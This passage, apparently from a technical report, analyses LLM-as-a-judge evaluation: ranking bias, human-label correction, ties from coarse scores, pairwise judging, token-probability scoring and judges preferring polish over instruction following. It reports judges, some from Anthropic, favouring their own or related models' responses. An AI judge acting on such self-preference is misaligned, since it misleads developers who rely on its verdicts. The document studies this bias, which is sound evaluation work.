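This is a worst case, and few judges will make all their mistakes in favor of the same system. But an agreement rate of 80% leaves room for a bias of 20 points, which is a good reason to distrust the common inference that a judge with high agreement can replace human evaluation. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), for example, cites GPT-4's agreement of more than 80% with people on MT-Bench as a sign that judges can do so at scale.

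The judge's own limits can also cause the bias. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80% of which are right. Systems X and Y both get all of those questions right, plus some that the judge gets wrong, for true scores of 85% and 90%. The judge scores X at 95%, because they agree on the 80% that both get right and the 15% that both get wrong. It scores Y at only 90%, since they share wrong answers on just 10%. The judge ranks X above Y because it marks a system down for every question that the system gets right and the judge gets wrong.

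Dorner and colleagues prove this for any set of systems that are right wherever the judge is right. They also tested less artificial cases on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is right on 79% of the questions, as the answer key for the ten best models on a public leaderboard. The resulting ranking was badly out of order but not completely reversed.

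#### Correcting the bias with human labels

An obvious remedy is to measure the bias and subtract it. In prediction-powered inference, a developer has the judge score many responses and has people label a small number of them. The estimate of a system's true score is the judge's average on the large set, plus the average difference between the human labels and the judge's scores on the small one:

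$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is a judge's score, $s$ is a human label, and $N$ is much larger than $n$. The estimate is right on average, but its precision depends on the small set. Dorner and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no scores and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method can do better than multiplying the number of human labels by

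$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. If the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the system's own true score, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. With 500 human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge, a developer gets at best the precision of 1,000 human labels.

In their tests on MMLU and MT-Bench with yes-or-no scores, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Larger savings are possible when checking a response is much easier than writing one. But the correction adjusts a system's average score and leaves each verdict unchanged, so it can fix a ranking without improving best-of-n selection.

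### A test on Chatbot Arena

Han and Kim (2026) tested whether the mistakes of real judges cancel in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, sample and analysis code before requesting the verdicts. Their data came from the roughly 140,000 conversations released with LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. In each Chatbot Arena "battle", a user sends a request to two anonymous systems and votes for one of the responses. Han and Kim left out battles in which the user hadn't chosen a winner and analyzed 4,000 of the rest, covering nine systems and 33 of the 36 possible pairs.

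Five LLM judges compared the responses in both orders. A system won a battle only if the judge picked it both times, and all other results counted as ties. Han and Kim then built a ranking from each judge's verdicts and another from the human votes on the same battles. They predicted that agreement on single battles would be low (median kappa below 0.6) but the rankings would be reliable (median Kendall's tau above 0.8), as many researchers believe.

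| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Kendall's tau with human ranking | System pairs in a different order (of 36) | System pairs that did not converge (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 16 |

Only the first half of the prediction was right. The median kappa was 0.22, but the median tau was 0.67, and the rankings varied from nearly identical to the human one to almost unrelated to it.

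If votes and verdicts split about evenly between the two sides of the screen, Flash-Lite's kappa implies that about 70% of its untied verdicts matched the vote. The other 30% or so were wrong by that standard, but after averaging, only two pairs of systems were in a different order. The same calculation gives about 54% for GPT-6 Luna, which is above half, so a large enough sample would eventually produce the right order if its mistakes were random.

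They don't look random. Luna scored Anthropic's systems 24.5 points higher against other providers' systems than voters did. Opus 5.5 favored Anthropic's systems by 10.1 points, and it ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine, where voters put it seventh. These leans are two to five times as large as the one that reversed the order in the example above. (The rankings alone can't settle the matter. With only nine systems, each judge's tau was within the range that random mistakes at the same rate could produce.)

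The shop can't get the benefit of averaging by asking a judge about the same two replies repeatedly, because the judge will usually repeat its mistake. When Han and Kim had the judges repeat 500 battles, Flash-Lite gave the same result in all three runs on every battle, and Luna, the least consistent judge, did so on 81% of them.

#### More verdicts

The last column of the table comes from a test of how much data each judge needs. Han and Kim took the 23 pairs of systems in which the human win rate was at least ten percentage points from 50%. For each pair, they drew 1,000 random samples of 25 battles, 50 battles and, where there were enough, 100 battles. A judge converged on a pair if, at one of these sizes, at least 95% of its samples gave the same winner as the full set of human votes.

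Flash-Lite and Haiku converged on 22 pairs with 25 verdicts each, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. So where these judges agree with the public about which system is better, their verdicts are less noisy than individual human votes. The other three judges did not converge on 26%, 35% and 70% of the pairs.

Some of those failures may disappear with more verdicts. A judge that favors the right system 53% of the time would fail this test because 100 verdicts are far too few to reveal such a small preference, whereas a judge that favors it less than half the time will never converge on the right answer. The test also favored the human votes, because the winner they had to reproduce was determined from those same votes.

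#### A second judge

A developer without human labels might check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheap judges in their study, Flash-Lite, Haiku and Luna, on the 23 pairs of systems where human votes had a statistically significant winner. On average, 80% of a single judge's significant conclusions matched the human result, compared with 90% of those shared by two judges.

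The whole improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Alone, Luna reached a conclusion on 14 of the 23 pairs and got seven right. When a second judge had to agree, eight conclusions remained and seven were right, but the developer had no answer for the other 15 pairs. Combining Flash-Lite and Haiku didn't help, because each judged 22 of the 23 pairs correctly and both got the same one wrong. Without human labels, the developer can't tell whether a second judge would filter out the first one's mistakes or share them.

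Han and Kim disclose that they registered six judges but dropped one, an open-weight model that would have needed another hosting account, after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. Dropping it can't have changed the finding about rankings, because even a perfect sixth judge would have raised the median tau only to 0.78, still short of 0.8. It could have changed the result on replication, which depends heavily on one bad judge out of three. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, so its poor results may not reflect how it performs in normal use.

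### Choosing a judge of responses or a judge of systems

In Han and Kim's table, the judges with higher kappas also produced rankings at least as close to the human ranking, so choosing a judge by its agreement on single battles would have worked well. Larger comparisons have found exceptions to this pattern.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) used 48 judges to score the responses of 63 systems to 500 difficult instructions. Forty of the judges were LLMs (ten models with four kinds of prompt each), and eight were reward models, which are trained to output a score. The paper compared each judge's ranking of the systems with a Chatbot Arena ranking. The highest tau was 0.83, for Qwen2.5-72B with a five-level verbal scale, and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82.

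They then compared these results with the judges' accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses. The more accurate judges did not always rank systems better. Gera and colleagues point out that RewardBench counts a judge's mistakes without regard to which systems they affect, so a judge that makes few mistakes can still rank one system too high if most of those mistakes favor it. They add that the mismatch could also arise because their prompts differed slightly from RewardBench's, or because the developers of some reward models may have tuned them to do well on that test.

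In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked judges by their accuracy on individual human preferences and by the quality of their system rankings. The two orders did not always match, so the judge that ranks systems best may not be the one to use for best-of-n, which requires choosing among responses to a single input.

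It is also easier to rank systems correctly when they differ widely in quality. Gao, Liu and colleagues note that popular automatic benchmarks have a Spearman correlation of around 0.95 with Chatbot Arena. When they counted only pairs of systems with similar ratings, agreement fell sharply, even though they had excluded pairs that people couldn't reliably tell apart. The five-point lean makes this drop likely. It would be harmless between systems with a true win rate of 90%, but it can decide the order when the true win rate is 60% and random mistakes have already reduced the lead to three points. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) makes the same criticism of tests in search, where adding systems of widely varying quality can inflate the correlation between two rankings. In the paper's own experiments, LLM judges missed small but statistically significant differences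 between search systems, and they favored systems built on LLMs.

High agreement between two rankings from the same judge doesn't show that either matches people's preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 compare 22 models in every possible pairing, which took 173,250 verdicts. They also tested the usual shortcut of comparing every other model with a single anchor model, using each of the 22 as the anchor in turn. The shortcut rankings had an average tau of 0.90 with DeepSeek-V3's full ranking but only 0.48 with Chatbot Arena's. Running all the comparisons would close the small gap between the shortcut rankings and the full ranking. It might not narrow the larger gap with the Arena's ranking, part of which may be due to the Arena's different prompts.

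### Are the human labels at fault?

All these studies count a disagreement between judge and human as the judge's mistake, but the human may be wrong. *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the site of that name, acknowledges that human preferences are noisy. A user may vote after skimming two long answers, or may have unusual taste. Votes are least reliable when the responses are about equally good, as they often are in best-of-n.

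Noise in the labels lowers the correlation between judge and labels even if the judge is unaffected. Suppose each label is the true quality $T$ plus random noise that has nothing to do with the judge. The noise adds nothing to the covariance with the judge's scores, but it does increase the variance of the labels. The reliability of the labels, $R$, is the share of their variance that comes from true quality, so $\mathrm{Var}(O) = \mathrm{Var}(T)/R$, and

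$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,T)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(S)\,\mathrm{Var}(T)/R}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R}$$

Noise in the labels lowers a judge's observed correlation with quality, an effect statisticians call attenuation. If the judge's true correlation with quality is 0.6 and the reliability of the labels is 0.5, the observed correlation is $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.42.

Label noise attenuates correlation more within inputs than across a dataset. Suppose true quality has a variance of 4 over the whole dataset but only 1 among responses to the same input, and the noise has a variance of 1 in both. The labels' reliability is then 0.8 across the dataset and 0.5 within inputs. A judge whose true correlation is 0.6 in both settings would have a measured correlation of about 0.54 across the dataset and 0.42 within inputs. Noisy labels can therefore create part of the gap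 between the two correlations, and a fair test has to allow for this.

Voter noise also limits how well a judge can do on single votes. If a voter picks the response that most users would prefer 70% of the time, a judge that always picks that response will agree with 70% of votes, and its kappa will be about 0.4. Flash-Lite's 0.30 looks respectable by comparison. Voter noise would also explain why Flash-Lite needed fewer verdicts than there were votes to settle some pairs, and perhaps why Gera and colleagues found judges that exaggerate the gap between strong and weak systems. Random mistakes by the judge should shrink that gap. But if the votes also contain random mistakes, the gap in human win rates has already shrunk, and a more consistent judge will show a larger one.

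Still, noise averages out over many votes, just as a judge's random mistakes do, so it can't explain why Luna was wrong about half the system pairs on which it reached a conclusion. It also can't explain the low within-input correlation of 0.30 in Landesberg's mathematics test, where the labels recorded whether each answer was correct.

#### Twelve judges against one voter

The hardest result to interpret comes from *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, an analysis Arena's research team published on September 30, 2026. Han and Kim report that the team had twelve models judge 1,460 English battles from that year. Most of the models favored their own responses and those of related models, and they agreed with each other far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

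It is tempting to conclude that all twelve models share a bias. Suppose, though, that a vote matches what most users would prefer with probability $v$, that the unanimous judges match it with probability $a$, and that their mistakes are independent of the voter's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$av + (1-a)(1-v) = 0.606$$

This equation has two unknowns, the voters' accuracy and the judges' accuracy. If voters are never wrong, the judges are right on 60.6% of these battles and share a serious bias. If voters are right 70% of the time, the judges are right on about 77%. If voters are right 60.6% of the time, the judges could be right every time.

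The unanimity counts somewhat against the judges. A response that twelve models all prefer should usually be clearly better, and voters should be less erratic about clear differences. But this assumes that the models and the voters care about the same things, and a voter may consistently prefer short, friendly answers to thorough ones.

Han and Kim ran into the same problem. In battles where none of their three cheap judges declared a tie, all three disagreed with the vote 15.8% of the time, compared with an expected 3.5% if their disagreements were independent. Shared bias would produce that result, but so would occasional votes for a response that nearly everyone else considers worse, because every competent judge would disagree with those votes. Two details suggest that noise in the votes explains a substantial part of the excess. The three judges shared a wrong conclusion about only one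 of the 23 pairs of systems, and noise mostly averages out when votes are combined for each pair. All three also disagreed with the vote less often when voters clearly preferred one system to the other.

Collecting many votes on each battle would show whether voters and judges disagree because votes are noisy or because the judges share a bias. Suppose a hundred users had voted on every battle in the Arena Team's analysis. If voter noise were the whole explanation, each vote would have a 60.6% chance of matching the judges when they were unanimous, and the majority would have agreed with them on about 98% of those battles. If the voters were reliable and the judges shared a bias, the majority would have disagreed with the judges on about 39% of those battles.

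## How coarse scores produce ties

A judge can also miss the best response by giving it the same score as a worse one. In Landesberg's main test, the judge used about 20 different scores, which would be about five points apart if evenly spaced. A 10-point difference in quality between responses to the same input typically changed the score by only 1.8 points, so two responses would have to differ by about 28 points in quality for their scores to differ by one step. Responses closer in quality than that often get the same score, and best-of-n then chooses between them at random.

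In the earlier example, four responses have labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four a score of 85, the choice is random, the expected label is about 0.74 and recovery is zero. If it gives the weakest response 80 instead, the choice is among the other three, the expected label is 0.76 and recovery is 13%. If only the best two tie for the top score, the expected label is 0.80 and recovery is 37%. The judge never ranks a worse response above a better one in these cases, but it still loses most of the possible gain.

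### How often scores tie

In the main test, 66.5% of pairs of responses to the same input had the same judge score, but only 16.1% had the same label. At least three quarters of the judge's ties were therefore between responses that differed in quality.

Ties for first place were even more common, occurring on 99% of a sample of 500 inputs. This figure can be higher than the share of tied pairs because a judge may rule out a weak response without picking a single winner. If the scores are 85, 85, 85 and 70, only half of the six pairs tie, but three responses share first place.

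On the pairs that the judge did separate, it agreed with the labels 67.6% of the time. A tie leaves the choice to a coin toss, which is right half the time, so Landesberg also counts each tie as half a correct verdict. That lowers agreement to 55.2%. In general, if $t$ is the share of pairs that tie and $p$ is the agreement on the rest, agreement with ties counted as half is

$$0.5 + (1-t)(p-0.5)$$

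A judge that ties on two thirds of pairs keeps only a third of its advantage over chance. The next table covers the five judges that Landesberg compared on 500 inputs. Its third column applies this formula to the first two columns.

| Judge | Tied pairs | Agreement on untied pairs | Agreement with ties as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 70% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 61% | 47.7% |
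| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.8% | 74.8% | 60% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 66.4% | 57% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.7% | 60.4% | 54% | 18.6% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 are about equally accurate when they give two responses different scores. But GPT-5.2 does so for 75% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 for only 40%, which probably explains most of the difference in recovery. Ties explain less of the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini ties slightly less often but recovers only half as much, because more of its untied verdicts are wrong.

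Some ties are correct. Deutsch and colleagues found that in one set of English-to-German translations, expert annotators gave both translations of a segment the same score in 53% of pairs, usually because neither had an error. A metric that prompts GPT-4 for a quality score tied on 69.6% of these pairs, while two metrics trained to predict human ratings tied on about 1%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore recommend an accuracy measure that credits a metric for ties that match the human ones. A correct tie also does no harm in best-of-n, since either response is as good as the other.

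### Why rescaling and finer scales don't help much

Calibration, which fits a curve from the judge's scores to the labels, can't break a tie. If two replies score 85 and the curve converts 85 to 0.72, both get 0.72. The same is true of any formula that uses only the score, because identical scores contain no information about which reply is better.

Isotonic regression, the calibration method Landesberg used, can even add ties. It fits a step function that never decreases, so scores on the same step become equal. This is one possible reason calibration slightly lowered the five judges' recovery.

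Corrections that use more than the score can break ties, but they can also make the order of the responses worse, as the correction based on response length did. When Landesberg fitted a more flexible model of this kind in the main test, agreement on untied pairs fell from 66.3% to 58.8%.

Another idea is to ask for finer scores. *CARE* (2026), a study of how to combine several judges, uses one prompt that instructs the judge to use the whole range from 0 to 100 and not to round to multiples of 5 without a reason. But judges don't always use the extra values. When *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* replaced a 9-point scale with a 99-point scale, ties fell from 35% to 24% of pairs for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5 and worst on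 one from 0 to 10. That result is for pooled scores, though, so it doesn't show which scale is best for choosing among responses to one input.

The number of available scores may not be the main problem. In a simulation, Landesberg kept the judge's random error fixed and varied only how finely it could score. Recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with 5. Using 20 levels should therefore lower recovery by less than three percentage points if the judge spreads its scores over them. The real judge did much worse, presumably because its scores varied mostly between inputs, and the responses to each input got nearly the same score.

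(Landesberg also rounded the real scores to 20 levels and found that recovery stayed at 20.7%, which the paper takes as evidence that coarse scores aren't the whole problem. But the judge was already using only about 20 values, so further rounding could hardly have made a difference.)

### Comparing two responses directly

Pairwise judging avoids most ties because the judge has to choose the better response. Landesberg tested it on 7,000 pairs that already had separate scores. The pairwise prompt allowed a tie only if the responses were indistinguishable.

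| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with ties as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery (best of two) | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The recovery figures are raised by 500 easy pairs, each with one deliberately bad response. A better test is the 3,662 pairs whose separate scores tied although their labels differed, which probably include few of the easy ones. The direct comparison produced a winner for 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the labels were close to 94.1% when they were far apart. If the same model made both sets of judgments, it could often detect differences that its separate scores didn't show.

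The same model may not have produced the results for both formats. The paper names GPT-5 for both, but as explained earlier, the stored scores may have come from the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano. If they did, part of the improvement from 21.1% to 61.2% comes from switching to a better model. The labels probably came from GPT-5 as well, which would make its pairwise verdicts look more accurate than they are.

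#### Choosing among four

Landesberg also ran a round robin, in which the judge makes all six comparisons among four responses to an input. This time the same judge clearly used both formats, and pairwise judging did worse.

| Judge | Inputs | Recovery, separate scores | Recovery, four comparisons | Recovery, all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 14.5% | 12.3% |
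| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 73.2% | 68.6% |

The full round robin also used more than twice as many tokens as separate scoring. But these samples are small. In the main test, recovery had a margin of error of about two percentage points with 5,000 inputs. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so similar data would give a margin of about 16 points with 100 inputs and 25 points with 40. Testing both formats on the same inputs should make the difference between them less noisy, but perhaps not enough to make gaps of 14 and 11 points convincing. The round robin results are weak evidence that pairwise judging is worse, but they are a good reason not to assume that the large gain on single pairs will also appear in best-of-four.

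Pairwise judging did do better in a larger test of 3,741 inputs with four responses each, where recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. But this test reused the verdicts from the test on 7,000 pairs, so it is again unclear which model produced the separate scores. It also had, on average, fewer than two of the six possible comparisons per input.

### Errors that pairwise judging adds

The round robin used one call per pair, so the judge saw each pair in only one order. Many judges would have given a different verdict in the other order. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models compare six answers to each of 650 questions and showed them every pair in both orders. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, as in ordinary best-of-n.

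The most consistent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted itself on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. GPT-5-chat did so on 14% and 44%. Feng and colleagues also gave the two orders to different human annotators, who disagreed on 15% of a sample of the easy pairs and 33% of the hard ones.

Pairwise verdicts can also be intransitive, meaning they don't fit any ranking. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D, then A, B and C have two wins each, and a random tie-break again picks the winner. *TrustJudge* (2025) traces some intransitive verdicts to ambiguous ties, as when a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C.

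Feng and colleagues measured intransitivity by counting how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question would have to change for all of them to fit a ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.1 changes on the hard version. Its verdicts conflicted between the two orders on 25% of the 15 pairs, and each conflict requires at least one change, so order effects account for at least 3.75 of the 4.1. Verdicts that hold in both orders therefore seldom contradict one another.

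Counting a win only when the judge picks the same response in both orders brings back some of the ties that pairwise judging was supposed to eliminate. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) used Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, to compare continuations of web text. Phi-4 returned a tie in only 0.3% of calls. But it chose the text shown first 58.1% of the time, and 22.8% of comparisons ended in a tie because the two orders gave different results.

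It is better to combine the results from the two presentation orders before choosing a winner. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better in one order and a 40% chance in the other. The two separate verdicts produce a tie, but the average is 65%, so A wins. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, combining the orders first raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1% when the prompt allowed ties.

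#### A stronger pull toward surface qualities

Pairwise judging can also make a judge's biases worse. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested pairwise and pointwise judging on MT-Bench and on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where one response follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't follow it.

| Judge | MT-Bench, pointwise | MT-Bench, pairwise | LLMBar, pointwise | LLMBar, pairwise |
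|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Pairwise judging was more accurate on MT-Bench and less accurate on LLMBar, though only slightly less for GPT-4o. Jeong and colleagues suggest that seeing two responses together draws the judge's attention to superficial differences. They read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts, and 64 of the explanations correctly described the flaw in the response the judge then chose.

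Ties may explain part of the reversal between the two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, Jeong and colleagues used the pointwise scores directly, so a judge could give two responses the same score when people preferred one of them. On LLMBar, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which makes ties much rarer. Pointwise judging may therefore have looked worse on MT-Bench than it would have with averaged scores.

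The paper proposes having the judge analyze each response separately, then compare the two using those analyses. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on LLMBar from 36.1% to 54.2%, and its accuracy on MT-Bench was slightly higher than with plain pairwise judging. GPT-4o gained less than half a percentage point on each benchmark.

### Averaging repeated scores

A judge may give two replies the same score on a single run even if it scores one higher on average. Suppose it gives reply A 90 on 40% of runs and reply B 90 on 20%, and otherwise gives 85. On any single run, the most likely score for each reply is 85, so they often tie. Over many runs, A averages 87 and B averages 86, so A wins.

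When Landesberg scored each response five times on 500 inputs and averaged the scores, ties for first place fell from 99% of inputs to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, which is 15 more correct choices for five times as many calls. Both accuracies are far above the 31.6% in the main test, so this trial probably counted accuracy differently, and only the change is informative. Rescoring only the top two responses when their scores were close reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per input instead of 20.

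*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found similarly modest gains when three judges checked summaries for factual errors. The majority verdict of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run. Turning off the randomness made the verdicts repeatable but slightly less accurate than those of an average random run.

### Finer scores from token probabilities

There is a way to get the average without repeating the call. A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and it calculates a probability for each possible next token before choosing one. A program can read the probabilities at the point where the judge is about to write its score and calculate

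$$\bar{s} = \sum_v p(v)\,v$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of score $v$. With the probabilities from the example above, this gives 87 for A and 86 for B in one call each. The same approach works for a judge that only answers yes or no. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) describes such a verdict as a one-bit version of the probability behind it, with most of the information about ranking thrown away.

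*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* compared the average score with the most likely one in 120 combinations of model, prompt and test data, and the average was more accurate in 92. When GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on the 9-point scale, the response with the higher average was the better one 72% of the time.

Token probabilities have also improved best-of-n selection directly. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) used three judges to select among generated images. Replacing their yes-or-no answers with probabilities raised the overall score of the selected images from 74.7 to 80.5 with one judge, from 75.3 to 78.8 with another and from 72.2 to 74.7 with the third.

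The probabilities are less useful when the text before the score already largely determines it. Asking GPT-4o for a short explanation before its score reduced the spread of its probabilities by more than half, and with Llama 3.1 8B the accuracy of the average on RewardBench fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. The probabilities behind pairwise verdicts can also be badly overconfident. In Landesberg's test on 490 pairs, the judge's probabilities above 80% for response A averaged 98%, but A was better in only 61% of those cases. Asking the judge to state a probability in words worked better. Stated probabilities above 80% averaged 88%, and A was better in 76% of those cases.

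In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, which an AI agent carries out on a computer's command line. With ordinary scores, 26.7% of pairs tied. Averaging 16 runs reduced this to 5.5%. Scores computed from token probabilities eliminated ties in a single run and were about as accurate as the 16-run average.

In one case, an agent had to speed up a slow database query. One attempt was correct, and the other failed because the agent never checked its new query against the real database. Gemini's output mentioned the difference but described it as minor. Over 100 runs with a 5-point scale, Gemini scored the correct attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times, so breaking ties at random would have picked the correct attempt about 56% of the time. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities,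 gave the right order in 69 runs and the wrong order in 31. With a 20-point scale, the split was 77 to 23. Finer scores raised accuracy but also turned some ties into wrong verdicts.

Kwok and colleagues then used the method for best-of-n selection, with a 20-point scale, eight repetitions and three criteria. GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task. The average attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, perfect selection would have reached 92.1%, and the judge's selections reached 86.5%, or 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with three attempts each, the average was 76.1%, perfect selection would have reached 84.4%, and the judge reached 78.2%, or 25% of the possible gain. Ties can't explain the remaining gap to perfect selection, because this judge no longer produced any.

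## How polish outweighs following the instruction

A judge that never ties can still rank the wrong response first, because its verdict depends on polish (length, formatting and tone) as well as on how well each response follows the instruction. When two decent drafts follow the instruction almost equally well but differ a lot in polish, polish can decide the verdict.

### A weighted sum

Suppose a judge's score for a response is

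$$S = a f + b p$$

where $f$ is the share of the instruction's constraints that the response meets, $p$ is its polish on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a$ and $b$ are the judge's weights. Let $a$ be 0.7 and $b$ be 0.3, so that following the instruction counts more than twice as much as polish.

The online shop's reply A meets all four constraints but is plain, with a polish of perhaps 0.2. Reply B meets only three because it promises a new delivery date, Thursday, but its warm tone gives it a polish of 0.9. With weights of 0.7 for the share of constraints met and 0.3 for polish, A scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 and B scores 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.795, so the judge picks B.

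Polish can't make up for following the instruction much less closely. If a third reply is as warm as B but is also 60 words long and never apologizes, it meets only one constraint and scores 0.445. With these weights, the largest possible difference in polish makes up for a difference in $f$ of at most 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

That is why the same weights do little harm across a varied dataset. If $f$ and $p$ vary independently and roughly follow normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_p$, the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher score to the response with the higher $f$ is

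$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{a\,\sigma_f}{b\,\sigma_p}$$

In a dataset that mixes good and terrible responses, $\sigma_f$ might be 0.3 and $\sigma_p$ 0.2. The judge then orders 91% of pairs correctly, and its scores correlate with $f$ at 0.96. Among several decent responses to one input, $\sigma_f$ might be only 0.05. If $\sigma_p$ is still 0.2, the judge orders 67% of pairs correctly and the correlation falls to 0.50.

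Only the ratio of the two spreads matters, though. Drafts from a single model tend to resemble each other in style as well as quality, so polish should do less harm in ordinary best-of-n than in a choice between different models' responses. (Some benchmarks take all their responses from one model for this reason.)

The formula also assumes that the judge detects B's promise. A judge that misses it finds no difference in $f$, so polish alone decides, and the verdict is the same for a different reason. Judges make both mistakes, but in most of the wrong verdicts whose explanations Jeong and colleagues read, the judge had identified the flaw in the winning response and given it too little weight.

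### LLMBar

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, introduced LLMBar, the first well-known test that sets polish against instruction following. It has 419 pairs of responses, and only one response in each pair follows the instruction. A hundred "natural" pairs come from existing preference datasets, which Zeng and colleagues edited and filtered until one response in every pair was objectively better. The other 319 pairs are adversarial.

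For the largest adversarial group (134 pairs), a program searched a collection of instructions for one worded similarly to the original but different enough to need another answer. A weak model, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, answered the original instruction. The competing response was an existing answer to the similar instruction, written by a stronger model or a person. For example, if the original asks for three uses of vinegar, the competing response might be a well-written explanation of how to make vinegar. The other adversarial pairs use similar instructions written by GPT-4 (92 pairs), attractive but unhelpful responses written by GPT-4 (47), or material that Zeng and colleagues wrote (46).

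Four judges based on ChatGPT compared the responses in each candidate pair for LLMBar in both orders, and the pair was discarded if most of the eight verdicts were right. LLMBar therefore measures how judges do on cases that had already fooled a weak judge, not how often polish misleads a judge in normal use.

With a simple prompt, GPT-4 picked the right response in 93.5% of the natural pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones. On the neighboring instructions described above, its accuracy was 64.2%. Pairs of human experts agreed with each other on 18 of 20 natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones. ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B barely reached chance on the adversarial pairs, even with better prompts. Three smaller models trained on preference data did worse, choosing the right response 31% to 38% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

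The same judges differed much less on MT-Bench and two similar datasets, so a developer who compared them there would have had little reason to expect such large differences on LLMBar.

Judges have improved since then. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models on about 200 LLMBar pairs in spring 2025. With a simple prompt, accuracy ranged from 66.5% for Llama 3.3 70B to 83.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result with any prompt, 87.0%. GPT-4o scored 73.4%, well below the 85.9% that Jeong and colleagues measured on the adversarial pairs. One reason may be that Soumik's prompt allowed ties, which always count as mistakes on LLMBar.

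Models released since then probably do better still. But even a perfect score on LLMBar would be limited evidence about best-of-n, because in many of its pairs the wrong response answers a different request, while reply B does nearly everything the shop asked.

### What predicts a verdict

LLMBar shows that judges can prefer a polished response to one that follows the instruction, but it doesn't measure how much each quality affects the verdict. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions in which a judge compares each system's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. They changed the prompt so that the judge gave a verdict on each of five criteria as well as an overall one, then calculated how closely the systems' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores.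 The table shows the averages for four judges.

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
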